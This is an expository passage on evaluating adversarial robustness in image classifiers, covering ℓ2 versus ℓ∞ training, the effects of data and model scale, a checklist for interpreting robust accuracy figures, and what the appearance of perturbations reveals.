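Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but in the ResNet comparison its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. The ℓ2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy against that attack, and the ℓ∞-trained one kept 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network kept 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%. ℓ∞ training doesn't always leave a network vulnerable to the JPEG attack either, since an ℓ∞-trained transformer kept 52.6% against it. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, classifiers trained on a much larger set of generated images scored almost the same with either norm (51.2%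 for ℓ2 and 51.5% for ℓ∞).

An average also hides a model's lowest accuracy. The ℓ2-trained ResNet has 0.3% accuracy against an attack that overlays coloured polygons, so its accuracy would be at most 0.3% if the attacker could choose among the eight attacks for each image. DINOv2's would be at most 14.2%.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) examined whether training on more data protects networks against more kinds of attack. They tested 36 networks on coloured geometric masks, unrelated objects, artistic renderings and other changes, with no limit on distance from the original image. The attacker had no access to the weights or gradients, so a search against one particular network might find masks that cause more errors. Six people, choosing from ten classes, correctly named more than 93% of the masked photographs at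 every mask strength.

The attacks' average success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in network size. The datasets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, just over four tenfold steps, so the fall across the whole range was about the same as for one tenfold increase in network size. Large networks tend to have large datasets, so neither simple trend isolates the effect of data or size. DINOv2 did best here too, ahead of networks trained on over a hundred times as many images.

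Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on masked photographs. The networks were then robust to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colours. As with the norms, training on one kind of change protected against only some related changes, and a description such as "geometric masks" was not enough to predict which ones.

### How to read a robustness figure

A reported robust accuracy needs five checks before anyone compares it with another:

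1. Find the set of allowed changes, and what it leaves out.
2. Find the budget and how the researchers chose it. Budgets in two norms may be matched by Euclidean length, by how often an attack succeeds or by how visible the changes are, and each choice can give a different comparison.
3. See whether several strong attacks agree, including one that doesn't use gradients. An ℓ∞-certified classifier's 61% under Wasserstein attack, for example, came from an attack that later proved weak.
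4. Have people label the successful attacks, because some may have changed what the image shows.
5. Look at the perturbations that succeed and compare them with ones made under another norm.

The classifier from Gowal and colleagues kept 66.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. That budget excludes large changes to a few pixels. Under an ℓ1 budget, which allows such changes, accuracy was 7.8%, so the ℓ∞ result doesn't show that the classifier is robust in general.

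The budgets are set by convention and don't make the two attacks equally visible or equally strong, so the gap between 66.7% and 7.8% doesn't measure how much worse the classifier is in ℓ1. It is safer to compare the classifier with others in the same norm, and the best one in ℓ1 kept 51.7%. Even within one norm, the budget can change the ranking. This classifier is third at 8/255 but first over the whole ℓ∞ curve. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places as the budget varied.

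The ℓ∞ figure seems reliable as a measurement. AutoAttack gave 66.5%, within two images of the result from Scionis and colleagues' own attacks. The two results differed more in ℓ2, at 64.2% and 62.7%, and the lower figure is the better estimate. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone is about three points either way, so a one-point lead over another classifier would be weak evidence of greater robustness.

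Some of the 333 failures may be images that people would no longer label correctly. When Bartoldson and colleagues checked another robust classifier at this budget, about 28% of its failures were of this kind. The same share here would be 92 images, but it may well differ between classifiers. Changes to the correct label are less likely to explain failures in ℓ1, because turning four pixels from black to white would use the whole budget and would rarely hide the object in a photograph.

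### What appearance adds

Two classifiers can have the same robust accuracy and fail in different ways. If the successful perturbations look like noise and people still see the original object, the classifier is responding to something that people mostly ignore. If the perturbations add visible parts of an object from another class, the photograph may lie near a boundary between classes that people would also recognise.

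We can't draw conclusions about a classifier from a perturbation's noisy look if the attack itself produced that look, as the sign step in ℓ∞ attacks can. Repeating the attack in ℓ2 would show whether the pattern remains noisy. A perturbation that succeeds at 1/255 is almost invisible whatever it contains, and a larger budget may reveal a shape. Noise may also consist of patterns that predict the label but that people can't interpret, in which case the classifier's sensitivity to it isn't arbitrary.

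A perturbation that resembles another class can mislead in other ways. With a large enough budget, an attacker can draw a new object on almost any photograph, so a successful attack doesn't show that the original was a borderline case. The classifier may also change its answer well before people do, as robust networks did in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. In that case the classifier is responding to a visible feature, but its boundary is in the wrong place.

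The feature may also be wrong, as when Boreiko and colleagues targeted "white shark" and cage bars appeared. A researcher who knows the target class may also see it in faint shading that others would miss. A better test is to show people who don't know the target the attacked images, at the perturbation budget used for the reported figure. If most of them still name the original object, the classifier is wrong, even if the perturbation strongly resembles something else.
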